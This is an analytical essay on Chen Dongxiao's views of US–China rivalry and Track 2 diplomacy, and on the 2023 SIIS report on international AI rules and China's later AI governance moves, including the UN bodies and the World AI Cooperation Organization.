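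The summit left the hardest disputes unresolved. Xi warned that mishandling Taiwan could lead to "clashes and even conflicts". According to Fudan University, Washington reportedly allowed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 processors each. The US government also required a share of the revenue and testing on American soil, which made Beijing worry about tampering. Nvidia had delivered none of the chips by late May. Xi made a return visit to Washington in September, and Wu Xinbo said the two sides agreed to more dialogue on trade, AI, military relations and regional conflicts. Chen's broad forecast of a long rivalry without a new Cold War has held so far, but the truce is too recent to be strong evidence for it.

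### The cooperation agenda that did not arrive

Chen also wanted the two countries to cooperate on sustainable development, his main example of a concept that China shares with foreigners. He argued that the pandemic threatened decades of progress in poorer countries, and hoped that sustainable development could be central to a new agenda with Washington.

The two countries made some progress at first. SIIS published a proposal for a US–China climate agenda in April 2021, and the two governments issued joint climate statements that year and in 2023. In between, Beijing suspended climate talks in August 2022 to protest House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In March 2025 the Trump administration told the UN General Assembly that it rejected the Sustainable Development Goals.

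This part of the essay has fared worst. After the Beijing summit, Jia said the two countries would probably cooperate mainly through people-to-people exchanges and joint law enforcement, including work against drug trafficking. Chen had picked a subject that was uncontroversial at the UN, but one government was willing to give it up over Taiwan and the other came to reject it outright.

### Is China only reacting?

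In Chen's essay, the United States does nearly all the provoking. American politicians become alarmed, adopt extreme policies and try to encircle China, while China grows, stays calm and proposes reforms. The obvious objection is that China's own behaviour helped produce the response. In May 2020, for example, three months before the essay appeared, China put heavy tariffs on Australian barley after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. Australia, which joined AUKUS the following year, had its own reasons to worry about China, and Chen doesn't discuss such reasons.

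The best reply is that the order of events in 2025 supports Chen. Washington raised tariffs first, and *Why China Retaliated Against Trump's Tariff War* (Ali, 2025) describes China's response as tit-for-tat. *Steering Sino-US relations in the right direction* (Zhao, 2026) adds that American threats won no concessions and that Chinese countermeasures brought Washington to the negotiating table. Chen could also point out that a shift in power alarms the declining side no matter how the rising side behaves, so his explanation doesn't depend on China being blameless.

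This works reasonably well for the tariff war, but not for Australia or other neighbours that have had disputes with Beijing. It will also get harder to tell whether Beijing is reacting or taking the initiative. Evan Medeiros, a former White House adviser on Asia, argues in Foreign Press' *How the US-China Race Shifted from Tariffs to Chokepoints* that 2025 fundamentally changed the competition. A government that can cut off rare earths has leverage even before anyone provokes it, and not only over the United States.

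### The case for Track 2

Chen discussed US–China relations again in the CSIS podcast released on 3 April 2025, just as the tariff war was starting. CSIS says he gave the host, Scott Kennedy, a "frank assessment" of relations in the late Biden and early Trump periods, though its summary doesn't include his verdict on either. He also strongly defended Track 2 dialogue as a way to think creatively about the world's biggest problems and propose reforms to global institutions.

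On 27 April, with American tariffs at their peak, SIIS and Carnegie China held a dialogue in Shanghai on a new framework for US–China relations. SIIS (2025) reported that Chen hoped for "more concrete results" and a more stable, mutually beneficial relationship. Evan Feigenbaum of the Carnegie Endowment said that many countries were struggling to cope with a fragmented world, which was changing the environment in which both powers operate. Official negotiators met in Geneva about two weeks later, but nothing suggests that the two meetings were connected.

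A better example is an online seminar on "redefining strategic stability" between the two countries, which Chen helped open in August 2022, according to SIIS (2022). Earlier that month, Beijing had suspended several military talks and the climate talks over Pelosi's visit. More than 20 Chinese and American scholars, including a retired Chinese major general, discussed threats to the relationship and ways to reassure each other. Wu Xinbo and Da Wei both attended, and four years later they were explaining the leaders' "strategic stability" formula to Chinese readers.

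The seminar shows that Track 2 can continue when governments stop talking. It is much weaker evidence that scholars supplied the formula, because nuclear experts had used the term for decades. Closeness to the government helps Chinese participants carry messages, but official talking points limit the creative thinking that Chen says the meetings are for.

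## Technology and artificial intelligence

Chen has said little about artificial intelligence in his own name. His longest comment is a paragraph in the 2020 essay on US–China competition, where he explains why technology unsettles Western liberals. He writes that AI and big data are overturning the way people live, and cites the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, who worried in *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* that the two technologies would leave ordinary people with neither freedom nor equality. Harari reasons that people will hand their decisions to algorithms that know them better than they know themselves, while wealth and power go to whoever owns the data.

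Chen thinks this fear is increasingly coming true, but treats it as a Western worry. He doesn't ask what it means for China, where the government and large companies also hold enormous amounts of data on ordinary people, and he doesn't propose any rules.

Chen has said even less about AI elsewhere. SIIS's summary of his April 2021 appeal for scientific cooperation doesn't mention it, nor does CSIS's summary of his podcast, *Communication Amid Competition with Chen Dongxiao* (Kennedy, 2025). His 2025 piece on the UN mentions "the risks posed by artificial intelligence" in a single clause, without specifying which risks. That clause appears to be all he published on AI between 2024 and 2026. He may well have discussed AI in closed meetings or less prominent Chinese talks, but the public record contains too little to show how he would govern it.

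### The SIIS report of 2023

Chen was also editor-in-chief of *International Rules of Artificial Intelligence* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2023), an SIIS report published in October 2023. It describes how countries are making rules for AI and advises China on how to respond. Its seven authors include Lu Chuanying, who runs SIIS's centre on cyberspace governance, Tian Li of Peking University, and two interns. A notice at the front attributes the views to the authors and not to the institute, so the report is weak evidence of what Chen himself thinks. But he did more than lend his name to it as SIIS president. The Chinese original comes from SIIS's International Communication Centre, which he directs, and the report was published in two languages, as he had told Shanghai's think tanks to do in 2021.

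The authors want China to turn its experience of governing AI into international rules while learning from other countries' ideas. They see rule-making happening on three tracks.

Lu and colleagues approve of the UN's work on AI governance. UNESCO's members adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, and in June 2023 Secretary-General Guterres backed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. They think this could take the UN from stating principles to running a regulator with some binding powers.

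On the Western track, they accuse the United States, Britain and the Netherlands of trying to "monopolize dominance" over the rules. Their American examples include NATO's AI strategy, AUKUS, and work on common standards with the European Union and the Quad (the United States, Australia, India and Japan). They call such groupings "small circles".

Developing countries have little say. The authors attribute this partly to weak AI industries and partly to the countries' own "lack of motivation and awareness", and tell them to "quickly awaken". They also call China the developing countries' representative, which doesn't fit well with that tone.

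The complaint about Western dominance is weaker in the Chinese original, which uses the same word, *zhudaoquan* (roughly, the power to lead or dominate), for what the West wants to monopolise and what China should strive to win. The English version has "dominance" for the West and "the initiative" for China. Either translation is defensible, but an English reader can't see that the authors want for China much the same thing they criticise in others. They could answer that China would lead through the UN, where every country has a voice, while the West would lead through exclusive groups.

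Lu and colleagues say international rules should cover five domains.

| Domain | What the rules are for | Examples the authors give |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Keeping AI consistent with human values, dignity and rights | UNESCO's recommendation, the EU's draft AI Act |
| International security | Restraining military AI and protecting nuclear facilities from AI-assisted attacks | The Red Cross's position on autonomous weapons, IAEA research |
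| Technical safety | Supervising, understanding and testing AI systems | International technical standards |
| Technological innovation | Letting the technology develop fully | National research plans in the United States, Japan, South Korea and China |
| Social development | Spreading the benefits through society | A UN-backed alliance on AI in manufacturing |

The last two are more about promoting AI than restraining it, which matches the paper's account of three Chinese values: the safe and orderly development of technology and industry, "responsible artificial intelligence", and open exchange between countries. Most governments would endorse the second and third, as well as the broad values in Chen's seminar remarks. The first is more distinctive because the paper starts from the reform-era slogan that development is the top priority, calls safety a precondition for development, and concludes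 that domestic rules must not sacrifice technological or industrial progress. The paper also calls for international rules to fully respect each country's own way of governing AI, which would leave outsiders little room to object to how a government uses AI at home.

They say China should work mainly through the UN, speak up for developing countries, and put economic development in the Global South first. It should also set up "stability" dialogues with the United States, Britain and other technological powers to prevent miscalculation, and draw on private companies, which they hope will become the "main force" in international rule-making. They admit that big technology firms are the main beneficiaries of the AI industry, but they don't discuss how to stop those firms from writing rules that suit themselves.

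### Technical safety and loss of control

Chen's own remarks leave out technical safety, but the report he edited covers it in more detail than one might expect from foreign-policy scholars. Lu and colleagues ask developers to follow three principles: "scalable supervision", interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities. AI researchers more often call the first "scalable oversight", and use it to mean ways of supervising systems whose work is too extensive or difficult for people to check directly. Lu and colleagues define it more loosely, as effective supervision throughout a system's development and use to prevent anyone from turning the system against human safety. Interpretability means understanding how a system reaches its decisions, and the tests are meant to find hazards early.

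The authors also call value alignment, the problem of keeping AI consistent with human goals and ethics, a core concern. They quote the 2023 statement in which hundreds of researchers and executives ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Their recommendations include hardly any of this. The programme for China doesn't mention testing models or what governments should do if people lose control of one. This omission is odd because Chinese diplomats had already raised the problem. Lu and colleagues take China's five official principles on AI, including "safety and controllability", from a UN Security Council meeting on 18 July 2023. At that meeting, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, compared unregulated AI to a "runaway wild horse" and said that people must be able to "press the stop button", but Lu and colleagues omit this requirement. The quotations from Zhang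 come from MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by an American nonprofit that warns about superhuman AI.

Xi has since gone further than the report. In July 2026 he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must keep refining measures to "forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS calls this Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. She isn't sure that he shares the worries of international safety researchers, because Chinese officials also use "controllable" to mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group thinks the change came because Chinese models are now close to the frontier. While they lagged, she says, officials could treat the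 safety of the underlying models as a distant problem.

### Britain's summit

The report came out shortly before Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Lu and colleagues wrote that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had "inadvertently revealed" his real aim of consolidating British and American leadership in future technology. They added that Britain wanted an international AI regulator in London so that it could control the debate over the rules.

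There is some truth in this, although Sunak was open about his ambition, saying in June 2023 that he wanted Britain to be the geographical home of global AI safety regulation. But inviting China fits poorly with an aim of keeping the rules in Western hands. China attended and, like the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration. The passage MIRI quotes from it calls many AI risks "inherently international" and says that countries can best deal with them by cooperating.

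Later events are stronger evidence against the accusation than China's signature, since a government may join a process it distrusts so that others don't write the rules without it. Britain set up a national safety institute, no international regulator appeared in London, and the next summits were held in Seoul and Paris. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how, after Bletchley, a group of internationally connected Chinese experts built a safety body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, that could take part in global talks on the most advanced systems. In May 2025 British and Chinese officials met in Beijing for a dialogue on AI, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Lu and colleagues had recommended such a channel.

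In February 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea hosted a similar meeting, a summit in The Hague on military AI, which the report describes in two ways. Early in the report, it is cited as an example of a Western club, because Russia wasn't invited. Near the end, the report presents it as showing that great powers can still cooperate, because China and the United States were among more than 60 countries that signed the joint statement. Both descriptions are fair, and the report could also have cited Bletchley as an example of such cooperation.

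### Universal rules or faster ones

The case for making AI rules at the UN is that AI crosses borders, so most countries will have to live with the rules whether or not they helped write them. Lu and colleagues complain that developing countries often have to accept standards that richer ones have set. In a July 2026 interview with Xinhua, the head of a Singaporean institute for the digital economy said global governance may create a new technological inequality if it only controls risks and doesn't help countries that lack computing power, data, skilled people and regulators catch up. He also thinks AI will be safer when more countries can govern it. That should appeal even to governments that care little about fairness, because someone can misuse a system from wherever regulation is weakest.

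Supporters of smaller groups can point out that only a few countries build the most advanced models, and that those countries could agree on how to test them without waiting for nearly 200 governments. They can also cite this report's chronology as evidence that smaller groups move faster. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted its AI principles in May 2019, two and a half years before UNESCO adopted its recommendation. UN expert meetings on autonomous weapons began in 2014 and have not yet produced a treaty. A small group's rules can also spread beyond it. In June 2019 the G20, which includes China, endorsed AI principles drawn from the OECD's.

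A small group looks like the better place to start on the most dangerous systems, provided that it includes both the United States and China. The Bletchley summit included both, unlike the American alliances on Lu and colleagues' list. The UN is better suited to questions of access and capacity, because a group of leading AI powers would have little reason to put other countries' needs first.

### From the report to Chinese policy

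Beijing has since done much of what the report recommended, but there is no evidence that Chen or the authors brought this about. The government issued its Global AI Governance Initiative on 20 October 2023, the same month as the report, so the report can hardly have had time to influence it. The initiative, as quoted by MIRI, supports discussions at the UN on creating an international institution to govern AI. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026) credits the initiative to Xi. The overlap more likely comes from shared official sources, since the authors had China's July 2023 principles to draw on.

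A declaration followed at the 2024 World AI Conference. *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance* (Cai, 2024) describes it as a way to extend the initiative and carry it out. A year later the conference released a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan. In the English text carried by Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, the plan makes the UN the "primary channel" for digital governance and supports a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue under the UN. It also calls for risk testing and for research into interpretability, which Lu and colleagues had discussed but left out of their advice to China.

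The UN adopted a resolution in August 2025 to create both bodies. At the launch of the dialogue that September, Ma (2025) called the resolution "a significant step forward" (*Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*). The panel assesses scientific evidence and the dialogue gives governments a place to talk. The step was fairly modest, since neither body can inspect or regulate anyone, as an AI version of the IAEA might.

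China's largest move was to create the World AI Cooperation Organization outside the UN. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025. The signing ceremony took place in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, a day before that year's conference opened, according to CGTN's *Does AI Governance Need a “Circle of Friends”?* (2026). Xinhua reported 29 founding members.

The next day, Xi announced aid for developing countries, according to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Over five years China will offer them 5,000 places on training programmes and seminars, and help 30 countries use a Chinese AI system for weather warnings. It will also develop AI application centres with six groupings, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. This is close to what Lu and colleagues had in mind for the Global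 South, though they also described Southeast Asia and the Middle East as "potential markets". Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, likewise sees the new organisation as a way to draw developing countries towards Chinese AI products. The training can still be useful, but the commercial motives give recipients a reason to keep other suppliers.

The report called the UN the "main stage" and didn't propose a new organisation. The 29 founders amount to about 15% of the UN's membership. Lu and colleagues accused Britain of wanting roughly the same arrangement, an international AI body in the host country's biggest city. Beijing presents the organisation as an answer to the Global South's requests, and Xi stressed the UN's important role in the same speech, at an event where Guterres also spoke. Schaefer finds the offer more attractive than China's earlier attempts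 at such bodies, because many countries can't afford the best American models and don't want to follow rules they had no part in making. She won't believe the organisation is gaining ground until a broader range of countries joins. Even Jiang (2026), a sympathetic Chinese scholar, warns in *WAICO落地后，推动全球南方人工智能合作还需打通三个堵点* that the risk of AI rules fragmenting between blocs keeps rising.

The great-power dialogues have been slower to start. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University writes that American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in May 2024 and then none for two years, until Xi and Trump agreed in May 2026 to resume them. The most concrete result so far came in November 2024, when, as MIRI records, Xi met Biden and publicly agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. The report barely discusses that danger, and its pages on nuclear risk are mostly about the security of civilian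 facilities.

The authors' most ambitious target was a binding treaty by 2026 to ban fully autonomous weapons, but none exists yet. In the Chinese original, they recommend that China help negotiate the treaty, while the English version reads as if China had already committed itself.

In 2023 Lu and colleagues wrote that competition between regulators would help produce a global framework based on consensus. Feng Shuai, one of the seven co-authors and by then deputy director of SIIS's institute for strategic and security studies, gave a much gloomier assessment at the Shanghai Forum in April 2026, saying this hadn't happened. Feng wrote in *Global AI Governance Is Being Disrupted by Rapid Technological Iteration* (2026) that the Chinese, American and European systems were advancing in parallel "without substantive convergence", and that progress at the UN was slow. Meanwhile, armed forces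 had built language models into their command systems and tested drone swarms in combat.

Feng still accuses Washington of using export controls as a blockade, but he describes both countries as building separate technological ecosystems, whereas the 2023 report blamed Western clubs. He speaks for himself, and a short conference talk can't show that SIIS as a whole has changed its position. He spoke three months before the signing in Shanghai. The new organisation gives governments another place to meet, but it can't close the gap he described unless the United States and the European Union take part.
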